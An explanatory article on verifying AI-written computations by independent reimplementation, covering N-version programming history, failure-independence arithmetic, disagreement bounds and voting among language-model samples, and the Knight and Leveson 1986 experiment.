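# Checking AI-generated computations by independent reimplementation

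## Why a computation is checked by writing it again

N-version programming means writing the same program more than once to check software or make it more dependable. Several people or teams each write a program from the same description, and all the programs run on the same inputs. Comparing the outputs, or taking a vote on them, shows where they differ. Engineers developed the method in the late 1970s, and early users applied it to equipment that lives depended on. Language models have made it relevant to much more ordinary work, because they write programs quickly and many of those programs compute numbers that nobody knows beforehand.

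Suppose a hospital manager gives a language model a file of the year's admissions and asks for the average number of nights per stay, counting any stay unfinished on 31 December up to that date. The model writes a program, runs it and reports a figure. The file has forty thousand records, so she cannot work out the average by hand, and there is no published figure to compare with the model's. She can, however, give the same file and description of the task to somebody else and ask for a second program, without showing them the model's program.

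The manager's description of what she wants is the *specification*, and each program written from it is a *version*. A *fault* is a mistake in a version's text or logic. A *failure* is a wrong output, or no output, on a particular input. A program with a fault may not fail on every input. Suppose the model's program has a fault that makes it skip every record with no discharge date. It still gives the right average if all the patients have been discharged by the end of the year. But if one patient stayed 2 nights, another stayed 4, and a third was admitted on 1 December and is still in hospital on the 31st, the average should be 12 nights, and the program prints 3 because it leaves out the third patient.

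Suppose the second program is also faulty and treats a missing discharge date as a stay of zero nights. On the same three patients it prints 2. Both versions have now failed on the same input, which is called a *coincident failure* whether or not the two wrong outputs match. Here the outputs differ, so the manager learns that something is wrong. If the second program had also skipped the incomplete record, both would have printed 3 and she would have had no warning. An *oracle*, a trusted source of the right output for any input, would show her that both outputs are wrong, but she doesn't have one.

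A faulty program will normally fail on a given input every time until someone fixes it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that we can still speak of its probability of failure, because nobody can predict which inputs it will receive in use. Each program has a set of inputs on which it fails, and the probability of failure is the probability that the next input falls in that set. An exact copy has the same set of failing inputs, so the manager gains nothing by running the model's program a second time or on another machine.

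### From spare hardware to separate programs

The idea of doing a calculation twice predates the electronic computer. Littlewood and colleagues note that Charles Babbage was probably the first to recommend using two computers, by which he meant two people. Hardware engineers later made the practice routine by building three copies of a component and adding a voting circuit that passed on whatever at least two of them produced. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis applied the scheme to programs in 1977 and 1978. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) summarizes their design as having N teams implement the same requirements document and a vote decide among the results.

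For the analogy to apply to software, the copies had to differ. Identical hardware copies are useful because parts wear out at different times. Software does not wear out, and any fault is in the program from the start, so identical copies all have it. *Software Fault Tolerance* (Simcox 1988), a memorandum for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, gives an example from the space shuttle's first orbital flight in 1981. Four main computers ran identical software, and a fifth, of the same make, ran a backup program written by a separate team. Twenty minutes before the scheduled launch, the backup failed to synchronize with the other four, and the countdown stopped. Engineers traced the problem to a timing fault in the software that the four main computers shared.

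The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces along the wing's edges that give extra lift at low speed. According to Simcox, two design teams worked separately to keep the programs independent, using different host computers and writing for different microprocessors. A central committee answered their questions about the common specification and made sure they chose different solutions. In flight, the system continuously compares the two outputs. If they differ by more than a set threshold, the system disconnects after a short delay and brakes hold the surfaces in place. The crew can fly and land the aircraft with frozen flaps, but flaps that move out of control or extend on only one wing are dangerous.

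The aircraft had logged 750,000 flying hours by May 1985 without a reported erroneous deployment. This good record is still too short to confirm the designers' target of less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours requires about 46,000 hours of running without a failure. At the same ratio, 750,000 hours support a mean of about 160,000 hours, roughly one six-thousandth of the target. The record also cannot show how much of the safety came from having a second program.

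Swedish State Railways handled disagreement between programs differently. In May 1978, a computerized interlocking began trial operation in part of the Gothenburg yard. An interlocking keeps a signal from clearing unless the track ahead is free and the points are locked. *Computer Controlled Interlocking System* (Andersson and Hagelin, 1981) describes two program sequences, written by two programming teams, that each process the state of the yard about once a second. Their results are compared outside the computer before any "clear" command can take effect. If the results differ, the signals turn red, and the trains are delayed but not endangered. Both sequences, however, worked from the same mathematical description of the safety conditions, so a mistake in it would have reached both programs. The description therefore needed its own check, and signalling and traffic experts had examined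 it in detail and tested it in a simulator.

Two programs were enough in both cases because each system had a safe state to fall back on. When a system has no safe state and must keep running, a disagreement between two versions doesn't show which is right, so designers add a third and use the majority result.

### The arithmetic of independent failures

A short calculation made the method attractive. Suppose each version fails on a random input with probability p, and one version's failure on an input doesn't change the probability that another fails on it, a condition known as *failure independence*. Then a *1-out-of-2 pair*, which counts as failing only when both versions fail on the same input, fails with probability p × p, or p².

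A majority vote among three versions goes wrong when at least two fail. If each version fails independently with probability p, the chance that exactly two fail is 3p²(1 − p), because there are three possible pairs, and the chance that all three fail is p³. These add up to 3p² − 2p³.

If p = 0.01, a single program gives a wrong answer on one input in a hundred. Both programs in a pair fail together with probability 0.0001, and a vote of three fails with probability 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298, or about once in 3,400 inputs. In theory, then, the vote is more than thirty times as reliable as a single program. By this measure the pair is better still, by a factor of up to three according to Bishop (1995) in *Review of Software Design Diversity*. But exactly one of the pair fails with probability 2p(1 − p), or 0.0198, so a system that stops at every disagreement will stop on about one input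 in fifty, even though one of its two programs has the correct answer each time.

Voting also helps only if each program fails less than half the time. At p = 0.5, the formula gives a failure probability of 0.5, so voting doesn't help. At p = 0.6, the vote fails with probability 0.648, which is worse than a single version.

All of this assumes that the programs fail independently. If two programs fail on exactly the same inputs, the pair fails with probability 0.01, just as one program would. If only a tenth of the inputs on which one program fails also make the other fail, the probability is 0.001, still ten times the 0.0001 given by the formula. Researchers properly tested the assumption in 1986 and found that it did not hold. The usual explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone who writes the program.

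### Agreement in place of an answer key

Engineers saw a second use for a pair of programs, which was testing them before either went into service. Testing a program normally requires inputs and their correct outputs, and the outputs are harder to get. If the manager wanted to test the model's program on a thousand invented admission files, somebody would have to work out a thousand correct averages. With two versions, a machine can instead generate the files, run both programs on each, and report only the files on which they differ. The tester takes the output to be right wherever the programs agree, so the second program serves as the test oracle.

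*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson's report of the 1986 test, calls this a common argument for writing programs in pairs. Its supporters expected the savings on testing to offset the cost of the extra version. Some also argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, since voting would make up the difference. One suggestion was that mail-order software from hobbyists might be good enough.

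The argument depends on separately written programs very rarely giving the *same wrong output* on the same input. This assumption is weaker than failure independence, because two versions that fail on the same input still reveal an error if their outputs differ. But agreement between the programs cannot test the assumption. If both skip incomplete records, they will agree on all thousand of the manager's files, and more files of the same kind will not reveal the error. Knight and Leveson found this problem in two earlier experiments, where the researchers assumed that matching outputs were correct and so could have missed any error the versions shared.

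Comparing programs still finds faults. In the Project on Diverse Software, a European nuclear-industry collaboration, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to shut down a reactor running at excessive power. After all three programs passed their acceptance tests, the project compared their outputs on some 600,000 test cases. Simcox reports that the comparison found seven further faults, all of which came from the specifications, not the coding. Two of the faults appeared in both the Norwegian and Finnish programs, so the project would probably have missed them if it had compared only those two programs.

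### What language models change

For decades the main obstacle was money. N versions cost about N times as much as one, according to a rule of thumb in *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a June 2026 post on the Shape of Code blog. The reactor project needed somewhat less than that because its teams shared part of the work. One version took nearly 1,000 hours, and all three together took nearly 2,300. The student programmers in the 1986 experiment had a much smaller task, but they still spent an average of about 48 hours each reading the specification, designing the program and debugging it. According to *Jas* (2026), a paper on writing software with AI, developers largely abandoned the method because of this expense and because the versions often failed together.

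Writing a program again now takes much less time and money. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), language models wrote programs for network tasks such as firewalls. The median program had 224 lines of Python, and an attempt took 258 seconds and cost $0.54. The tasks differ too much from earlier ones for an exact ratio, but the time needed has fallen roughly from a working week to four minutes. Ron and colleagues used coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct programs by themselves, to produce 69 candidate programs from a single specification.

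The purpose of the method also changes when extra versions are easy to produce. An aircraft designer might want three programs running continuously and voting, but most people who ask a model for a number just want to know whether to believe that one result. *Jas* therefore proposes comparing the versions during testing and dropping the vote, which a single developer can now do. This brings back the old argument about oracles, along with its assumption. People still have to write a specification clear enough to build two programs from and find out which program is right when they differ, and that work is as slow as before.

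The manager can get her second version from three places. The easiest is the same model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request in a fresh conversation will often produce a different program. The conversation has to be fresh because a model that can see its earlier program may rework it instead of writing a new one. Both programs still come from the same training, so if the model tends to skip incomplete records, both may well skip them.

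A different model, preferably from a different company, costs about as much and was trained separately, though it is hard to tell from outside how separate that training was. Ron and colleagues used models from several vendors, and they list shared training text and overlapping model lineages among the factors that could make their versions fail together.

A person takes hours or days to write the second version, while a model takes minutes. But a colleague who has handled admission records may know that a blank discharge date usually means the patient is still in the hospital, and will have learned to program differently from any model. The colleague should not read the model's program first, because a reviewer who starts from existing code can repeat its mistakes. Whoever writes the second version has only the manager's description to work from. If the description doesn't say whether a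 same-day visit counts as a stay of zero nights or as no stay at all, the model, its competitor and the colleague will each have to guess, and they may make the same guess.

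## Comparing the outputs: what disagreement proves and what a majority picks

The manager can run her two programs on this year's file and see whether the figures match. That takes a minute, but programs that match on this file may differ on next year's. For a fuller comparison, she can run every version on many generated inputs and put the outputs into a common form before comparing them. If the outputs differ, she can either stop and look for the cause or, with three or more versions, use the majority output.

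### Running the comparison

The inputs have to include the cases that the programs treat differently. A thousand invented admission files in which every patient has a discharge date will not distinguish a correct program from one that skips blank discharge dates. Software testers often generate inputs by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on randomly changed copies of existing inputs. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fuzzes one program for a minute, keeps the inputs that make it execute new parts of its code, and then runs all the other versions on those inputs. This takes little computing time, but it explores the code of only one version and can miss a case that this version doesn't treat separately.

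A language model can also propose the inputs. Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, asked a model for ten kinds of input, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, and then for several examples of each. For the manager, the kinds might include a patient still in the hospital, a same-day visit and an empty file. They tried this on a version of HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 short Python tasks, that has extra tests. One comparison used the same hundred programs per task, written by Gemini 3 Flash, and changed only the inputs. Choosing a program from the largest group with matching outputs gave a correct one on 97.2% of tasks with the model's inputs, 89.4% with random inputs, and 86.6% with only the examples in the task description. The number of inputs mattered less. In a separate run, five inputs gave 95.1%, ten gave 96.3% and thirty gave 97.0%, and fifty did no better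 than thirty.

Generated inputs also have to be valid. If an invented file has a patient going home before arriving, the manager's description doesn't cover it, and a difference between the programs means little. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had a model write 100 small programs per task to check whether an input obeys the rules, and kept an input only if at least 75% of them accepted it.

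Every version then runs separately on every input, with a time limit. A crash is worth recording as an output. Jiang and colleagues tested a common rule that discards any program that crashes on even one generated input. Under this rule, the vote selected a correct program for only 44% to 77% of the HumanEval tasks, depending on the model and its settings. Under rules that recorded crashes as outputs, it did so for 92% to 99%. On some tasks every program crashed at least once, often on an odd input that the task never intended, so the strict rule left no programs to choose from.

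Before comparing outputs, the tester has to remove differences that don't matter, such as "12" versus "12.0". Jiang and colleagues round decimals to six places and record the type of an error but not its message, which can change from run to run, while He and colleagues convert outputs to text, unify the line endings and strip trailing spaces. Trivial differences left in the outputs cause false alarms, but too much tidying hides real differences. If the manager rounded her averages to whole nights, 5.2 and 5.4 would both become 5, hiding a difference that adds up to 8,000 nights over forty thousand records.

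A strict comparison puts two versions in the same group only if their outputs match on every input. A looser one measures the share of inputs on which their outputs differ, so two versions that differ only in one rare case still count as close.

### What a disagreement proves

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, worked out how much a tester can learn from disagreement alone. They treat the language model as a source from which one can draw programs at random. For a given task, let Π be a program drawn from the source, X a random input, and f\* a reference program that gives the right output for every input. The *error* is the probability that a drawn program gives a wrong output:

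E = P( Π(X) ≠ f\*(X) )

*Incoherence* is the probability that two programs, Π₁ and Π₂, drawn separately for the same task, give different outputs:

I = P( Π₁(X) ≠ Π₂(X) )

Nobody can measure E without f\*, which is an oracle. Anyone can measure I by running programs. The two are linked by a short theorem:

I ≤ 2E

If the two programs give different outputs on the same input, at least one of them is wrong, because the right output can match at most one. The probability that the outputs differ is therefore no more than the probability that at least one program is wrong. That probability is at most E + E, the sum of the two programs' separate probabilities of being wrong.

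The proof holds even if the programs tend to fail on the same inputs, so it is much safer than the p² calculation for a pair, which assumes independent failures. It also applies to programs from two different sources, such as a model and a colleague, because I is then at most the sum of their two errors.

In practice the tester uses the inequality as a lower bound on error, E ≥ I/2. If the model's programs disagree on 20% of random files, they are wrong on at least 10% of files on average, and may be wrong on far more. If three programs in ten fail on some input, all with the same wrong output, two random programs differ with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The theorem then gives a lower bound of 0.21, and the true error is 0.3. If nine in ten fail in the same way, two programs differ with probability 0.18, so the bound is 0.09 although the true error is 0.9. If all ten fail in the same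 way, the incoherence is zero, and so is the bound.

How many comparisons does it take to be reasonably sure that a source has little incoherence? In each trial the tester draws two new programs and one new input. If the incoherence is at least ε, a single trial shows agreement with probability at most 1 − ε, and N trials in a row all show agreement with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. To keep this probability down to δ, the tester needs

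N ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε)

With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.1, so 299 trials are enough. If the incoherence were 1% or more, 299 agreements in a row would happen at most one time in twenty. Measuring the incoherence to within one percentage point at the same level of confidence takes 18,445 trials, by another formula in the paper, log(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Even 299 trials require 598 programs, which would cost about $320 per task at the 54 cents per attempt in *When Talk Isn't Code*. Valentin and colleagues therefore draw a fixed handful of programs once and take all their pairs from it, since inputs cost almost nothing. The bound then covers only the programs drawn. If the manager's two programs agree on 299 random files, she can be fairly sure that they differ on fewer than 1% of such files, but she has learned almost nothing about what a third program from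 the same model would do. Suppose one in twenty of the model's programs handles blank discharge dates correctly and the rest skip them. A handful of ten will contain no correct program 60% of the time, and then the programs will never disagree over the blank dates, however many files she tests.

Valentin and colleagues drew ten programs per task from each of 16 language models, none newer than mid-2025. The tasks came from HumanEval and from 426 hand-checked problems in Google's MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems). They generated 1,000 inputs per task by altering the test inputs supplied with it. Both collections include reference programs, so the researchers could check afterwards which tasks had errors. They counted a task as erroneous if any of its sampled runs gave a wrong output, and as detected if any sampled pair of outputs differed. On average, disagreement detected 69% of the erroneous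 tasks in MBPP and 66% of those in HumanEval.

The second program brought the largest gain. With GPT-4o, two programs per task detected 40% of the erroneous MBPP tasks, five detected 64%, and ten detected 72%. Going from ten programs to fifty raised this to only 81%, while the total cost for the collection rose from about $9 to $44. On HumanEval, the same increase raised the rate from 70% to 82%. Using 10,000 inputs instead of 100 added about six percentage points on each collection.

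The averages hide large differences between models. Disagreement detected over 90% of the erroneous tasks for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with many errors, but for Claude 4 Sonnet it detected 40% on MBPP and 28% on HumanEval. Claude 4 Opus had a mean error of 6.3% over all HumanEval tasks and 6.0% over those on which its programs never disagreed, so agreement barely lowered the expected error. Pairs of its programs gave different outputs on fewer than 1% of inputs, which means that it repeated most of its mistakes each time it wrote a program. Some of these may not be the model's mistakes, because if a task's description is ambiguous or its reference program is wrong, ten sensible programs can agree and still count as errors.

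A tester can make the samples more varied by raising the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. With GPT-4o, raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the detection rate on MBPP from 54% to 81%.

### When the comparison misleads

Valentin and colleagues write that their method never produces false positives, meaning that it never flags a source with no errors. Their proof relies on the fact that two different outputs can't both be right, which is true only if every input has exactly one right output. Their definitions guarantee this by comparing every output with that of a single reference program, but real tasks often allow more than one right output.

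Suppose the manager asks for the three wards with the longest average stay, and two wards tie for third place. One program lists the first of them, the other lists the second, and both are right. The theorem still holds, because it counts any difference from the reference program as an "error", even when nobody made a mistake. The manager can avoid the problem by adding a rule for ties to the description. For tasks with very many valid answers, such as drawing up a staff rota, the tester needs a program that checks whether each output obeys the rules, rather than whether two outputs are equal.

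Gaps in the description have a similar effect. If the two programs handle same-day visits differently, their averages will differ even though both are consistent with what the manager wrote. The disagreement is still useful because it shows her that her figure depends on a decision she has not yet made.

Rounding causes another kind of false alarm. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so the order of steps in a calculation can change the last digits of the result. In *Tolerant Comparison*, Hui gives the example of 100 × 0.07, which differs from 7 by about 0.0000000000000009 on an ordinary computer. The usual remedy is a tolerance. In the programming language Hui describes, x and y count as equal if |x − y| is at most a small number t times the larger of |x| and |y|.

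With more than two versions, grouping outputs by a tolerance can be ambiguous. If the tolerance is 0.1 nights, 5.00 matches 5.08 and 5.08 matches 5.16, but 5.00 doesn't match 5.16, so it is unclear whether these are one group or two. Rounding first doesn't solve this, because almost equal numbers can round to different values, as 0.12345649 and 0.12345651 do at six decimal places. *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, by Kim, Vouk and McAllister, describes a worse case. Five versions return 3.4, 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 and 3.3, and the tolerance is slightly more than 0.1, so all five agree. But if the acceptable values are 3.4 to 3.6, only the first version is right, and a voter that returns one of the five at random has a one-in-five chance of choosing it.

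No tolerance can fix the *consistent comparison problem*, which Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) identified in *The Consistent Comparison Problem in N-Version Software*. It arises when a program decides what to do by comparing a calculated number with a threshold. Suppose the hospital flags any ward where more than 7% of patients return within a month, and one ward has discharged 100 patients and readmitted 7 of them.

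- Version A divides 7 by 100, multiplies the result by 100 and gets 7.000000000000001. That is more than 7, so it flags the ward.
- Version B multiplies 7 by 100, divides the result by 100 and gets exactly 7. It does not flag the ward.

The two calculations differ by less than a millionth of a billionth, but the outputs are "flagged" and "not flagged", and no tolerance makes those equal. Version A's formula is correct, even though it treated a rate of 7 as more than 7. A programmer who works with rounded numbers cannot promise that every result will fall on the correct side of a threshold. Putting the tolerance inside the programs only moves the problem to a different threshold. If both versions treat anything up to 7.000001 as 7, they can still disagree about a ward whose rate is almost exactly 7.000001. Brilliant and colleagues showed that when versions compare the results of such calculations,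 nothing can guarantee that they will reach the same decision.

Rounding differences can also leave a vote without a majority. If a calculation applies two thresholds one after the other, three fault-free versions can produce three different outputs. Random test data will seldom fall close enough to a threshold to cause this, but real data may, because round figures such as 7 in 100 are common. In this example, the description could remove the problem by asking for a whole-number comparison of 100 times the readmissions with 7 times the discharges. Where that is not possible, each version can print the calculated rate next to its decision, so the tester can see when the rates differ only in the last digit.

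Comparison can also miss errors when there are too few possible outputs. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, distinguish agreement from correctness for this reason. If the output is "flagged" or "not flagged", two versions that fail on the same input always give the same wrong output. With ten possible outputs, and all the wrong ones equally likely, they match one time in nine. So the manager will catch more errors if she asks both programs for the number of stays and the total number of nights as well as the average.

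### Choosing an output by vote

When two versions disagree, the manager has to work out which figure, if either, is correct. With more versions she can use a vote, and the result depends on the voting rule. If five versions return 12, 12, 3, 2 and 7, no output has the majority that the classic scheme requires. *Consensus voting* selects the most common output, 12, even without a majority.

The rule that voting helps only if each version fails less than half the time applies to strict majorities. Consensus voting picks the most common output, even if it falls short of a majority. Suppose each version is right 30% of the time, and its failures are spread evenly over ten wrong outputs, at 7% each. The right output will then usually be the most common one, though it will rarely have a majority. Kim and colleagues consider versions that are equally reliable and fail independently, with r possible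 outputs and all the wrong ones equally likely. They state that consensus voting then beats majority voting as long as each version is right more than 1/r of the time.

Their own method, *maximum likelihood voting*, also takes each version's track record into account. Suppose a version that is right 90% of the time answers "yes", and two versions that are right 60% of the time answer "no". If "yes" is correct, the probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If "no" is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. "Yes" is four times as likely, so the method picks it over the majority's answer. The calculation assumes that the versions fail independently. Kim and colleagues tried the method on 20 versions of an aviation program whose failures were strongly linked, and it still did better than the other kinds of voting. The manager can't use it for programs that a model has just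 written, because they have no track record.

Voting among many samples from one language model was first used for answers to questions, not for programs. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model work through the same problem 40 times, with some randomness, and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. They reasoned that many routes can lead to a problem's one right answer, while mistaken routes tend to lead to different answers.

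The method works only if answers can be matched, and two correct programs almost never have the same text. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, therefore compared programs by their outputs. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), the system first ran its candidates on the examples in the problem statement, which removed about 99% of them but could leave tens of thousands. A second model then wrote new test inputs, and the system grouped programs that produced the same outputs. It did best by submitting one program from each group, starting with the largest. Contest rules allowed several attempts per problem, so it didn't have to rely on the largest group alone.

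A year later, *CodeT* added the model's own tests to the vote. The model writes both programs and tests with expected outputs. As Jiang and colleagues summarize it, the system ranks a program highly if it passes many of the tests and many other programs pass the same ones. The tests help if the model can produce the right output for simple cases, but not if the tests and the programs share a misinterpretation of the task. For example, if the model interprets the task as excluding unfinished stays, it may write a test with an expected output of 3 nights for the manager's three patients, and the faulty program will pass.

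Several recent methods have gone back to generating only inputs. A method by He and colleagues sorts the programs into two groups by how often their outputs differ, and returns the most typical program of the larger group. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (Launer, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives each program a point whenever another program has the same output on an input, and returns the program with the most points. This avoids splitting the vote among correct programs that differ only on a rare case. The exact way of counting seems to matter little. Jiang and colleagues compared their own counting rule with two others on the same programs and inputs, in 18 combinations of model, settings and task collection. They found no statistically significant difference between their rule and either of the others.

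### Where more samples stop helping

The first few samples bring most of the gain. He and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano write several programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest-style programming problems. The chosen program was correct on 47.4% of problems with 1 program per problem, 51.9% with 4, 53.8% with 8 and 54.4% with 18. The first three extra programs added 4.5 percentage points, and the last ten added 0.6.

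The accuracy of voting on mathematics answers levels off in much the same way. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from a small Llama model. The most common answer was right on 45% of problems after about 64 samples, and further samples hardly raised that share. At least one of the 256 answers was right on 88% of problems, so on many problems the model produced the right answer but gave a particular wrong answer more often.

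| Source | Model and task | One output correct | Voted output correct | At least one sample correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | PaLM 540B, school mathematics | 56.5% | 74.4% (40 samples) | not given |
| Bay and Yearick | Llama 3.2 1B, competition mathematics | about 27% | 45% (64 samples) | 88% (256 samples) |
| He and colleagues | GPT-4.1 nano, contest programs | 47.4% | 54.4% (18 samples) | not given |
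| Launer and colleagues | Qwen3 4B Instruct, contest programs | 30.8% | 41.2% (64 samples) | 48.9% (64 samples) |
| Jiang and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, short programs | 96.3% | 96.3% (50 samples) | 98.8% (50 samples) |

Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the differences between columns matter more than the absolute values. When a single program is nearly always right, as in the last row, voting can add little. It can even lower accuracy, because the samples must vary, which requires some randomness, and randomness lowers the quality of each program. On the MBPP tasks, Gemini 3 Flash at its medium setting wrote a correct program 95.2% of the time with the randomness turned off. Voting among 50 varied programs lowered that to about 92%.

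The curve flattens because, with more samples, the vote converges on the model's most common output, whether right or wrong. On problems where that output is wrong, extra samples make the vote more likely to be wrong. An average score can hide this, as *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) shows with models that each average 75% accuracy. If a model always solves two thirds of its problems and gets each of the others right one time in four, voting lowers its score from 75% towards 67%.

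The effect is clearest on hard problems. Samadi and colleagues had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, write 5,000 programs for each part of the problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students that allows 50 submissions per problem. They grouped the programs by behaviour and tried several ways of deciding which groups to submit first. Starting with the largest groups earned 299.9 points out of 600, about the same as the 300.1 earned by submitting programs at random, because correct programs were so rare that a group's size didn't indicate its quality. The extra programs helped only when the model instead compared programs from different groups two at a time and ranked the groups by wins, which raised the score to 446.8, enough for a gold medal.

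Wrong majorities also tend to recur on the same problems. Across their 18 combinations, Jiang and colleagues found 119 cases in which their vote passed over a correct program. These cases involved only 52 different problems, 34 of which appeared in more than one combination. All the models were from Google's Gemini family, so the result doesn't show whether a different company's model would have made the same mistakes.

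Launer and colleagues used the majority vote to train a model, rewarding Qwen3 4B whenever its program matched the majority of its own samples. The chance that a single program was correct rose from 30.8% to as much as 36.9%. But the share of problems on which at least one of 64 programs was correct fell from 48.9% to between 44% and 47%, although the margins of error are wide. They attribute the lack of further progress to the model's tendency to produce wrong solutions that agree with each other, which the training then rewarded.

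## The Knight and Leveson experiment

Long before language models wrote programs, engineers worried that different programmers would make the same mistakes. By the early 1980s several teams had tried N-version programming, but none had designed an experiment to test whether the versions failed independently. John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine, tested this with 27 programs written for the same task. They ran every program on the same million inputs and compared the number of coincident failures with the number expected if the programs failed independently.

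### One specification, 27 programs

The task, called the launch interceptor problem, came from an aerospace company. The program is part of an imaginary anti-missile system. It receives up to 100 points from a radar and checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Other inputs determine how it combines the results with "and" and "or". It allows a launch only if every relevant combination is true.

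The Research Triangle Institute, an American research organization, had already used the task in a three-version study and found ambiguities in its specification. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification with those problems in mind, because they could have learned little about the programmers from coincident failures caused by a faulty specification. Ron and colleagues reused this specification for their coding agents in 2026.

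Nine students at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, all in graduate or senior-level computer science classes, each wrote a program in Pascal. Their instructors told them not to discuss the project with each other, but let them consult any book and work in any way they liked. Students sent questions about the specification by e-mail, and if a question revealed a general flaw, everyone received the answer. The students also received a function for comparing decimal numbers, so that rounding differences would not look like failures.

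Each student received 15 sample inputs and their correct outputs for debugging. The finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson generated a different set of 200 for each program, because a shared set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them.

They then ran the programs on a million random inputs, using 15 computers between May and September 1984. For each input, a program had to produce 241 true-or-false values: a 15-by-15 table, a list of 15, and the launch decision. One wrong value, or a crash, counted as a failure. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If one occurred every ten minutes, a million would take about twenty years.

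Unlike the hospital manager, Knight and Leveson had an oracle, a "gold" program that had run on several million test inputs in the earlier study. They translated it from Fortran into Pascal and reviewed it again. If the gold program alone had been wrong on some input, all 27 versions would have seemed to fail there together, but no more than eight ever failed on the same input. A fault common to all 28 programs would have gone undetected, but it could only have made coincident failures seem less frequent than they were.

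### How often the programs failed together

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The median program failed 97 times. The worst failed 9,656 times, on just under 1% of the inputs, and accounted for about half of all the failures. Most of the students had underestimated the reliability of their own programs, with guesses as low as 75%.

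Even so, two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Two versions failed on 551 of these inputs, three on 343, four on 242, and five to eight on the other 119. Two inputs each caused eight versions to fail.

Every shared fault in the first analysis occurred at both universities, so having the same teachers alone does not explain the shared mistakes. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed together. As a 1-out-of-2 pair, they fail exactly as often as the Virginia program alone.

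To test independence across all the programs, Knight and Leveson worked out how many coincident failures chance would produce. Let p₁ to p₂₇ be the 27 versions' probabilities of failure. If the versions fail independently, the probability that none fails on a given input is

P0 = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

To get the probability that only version 1 fails, replace the factor (1 − p₁) with p₁. Doing this for each version in turn and adding the results gives the probability that exactly one fails:

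P1 = P0 × [ p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇) ]

In all remaining cases more than one version fails:

Pmore = 1 − P0 − P1

With the failure rates from the experiment, P0 is 0.981165 and P1 is 0.018708, which leaves 0.000127 for Pmore. If the versions failed independently, two or more would fail on the same input about 127 times in a million. In the experiment this happened 1,255 times, nearly ten times as many.

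Could that be luck? The number of coincident failures, K, would vary by chance from one set of n inputs to another. The test statistic z expresses the gap between the actual and expected numbers in standard deviations, the usual measure of such variation:

z = (K − n × Pmore) / √( n × Pmore × (1 − Pmore) )

The gap is about 1,128 inputs, and one standard deviation is about 11. Knight and Leveson report a z of 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

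The size of z shows how strong the evidence is, not how strongly the failures are linked. With the same failure rates and only 100,000 inputs, z would have been about 32. Nor does z show how much a second or third version helps. That follows from the published counts, averaged over all 351 possible pairs and 2,925 possible trios:

| Failures per million inputs | In the experiment | If failures were independent |
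|---|---|---|
| One version | 702 | 702 |
| Both versions of a pair | 13 | 0.36 |
| Majority vote of three | 37 | 1.1 |

A vote among three versions failed about one nineteenth as often as a single version. That is a large gain, but if the versions had failed independently, the failure rate would have fallen by a factor of more than 600.

### The faults behind the failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs. The number of faults in a version was a poor predictor of how often it failed. One version had seven faults and failed 883 times, while the version that failed most often had three. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Others were slips that only one programmer made. One such slip, passing the vertical coordinate of the wrong point to a function, caused 1,297 failures.

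Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles when the specification asked them to compare the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, but near zero the cosine hardly changes. An angle of 0.001 radians has a cosine of 0.9999995, and an angle twice as large has a cosine of 0.999998. A comparison that ignores differences smaller than a hundred-thousandth treats these cosines as equal, though it would tell the angles apart. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures per version, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times.

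The other shared mistake concerned three points in a straight line. A program can detect this from the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if that point is at the end of the line and 180 degrees if it is between the other two. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused one version to fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of the second version's algorithm was different. The first version also failed in all 37 of those cases.

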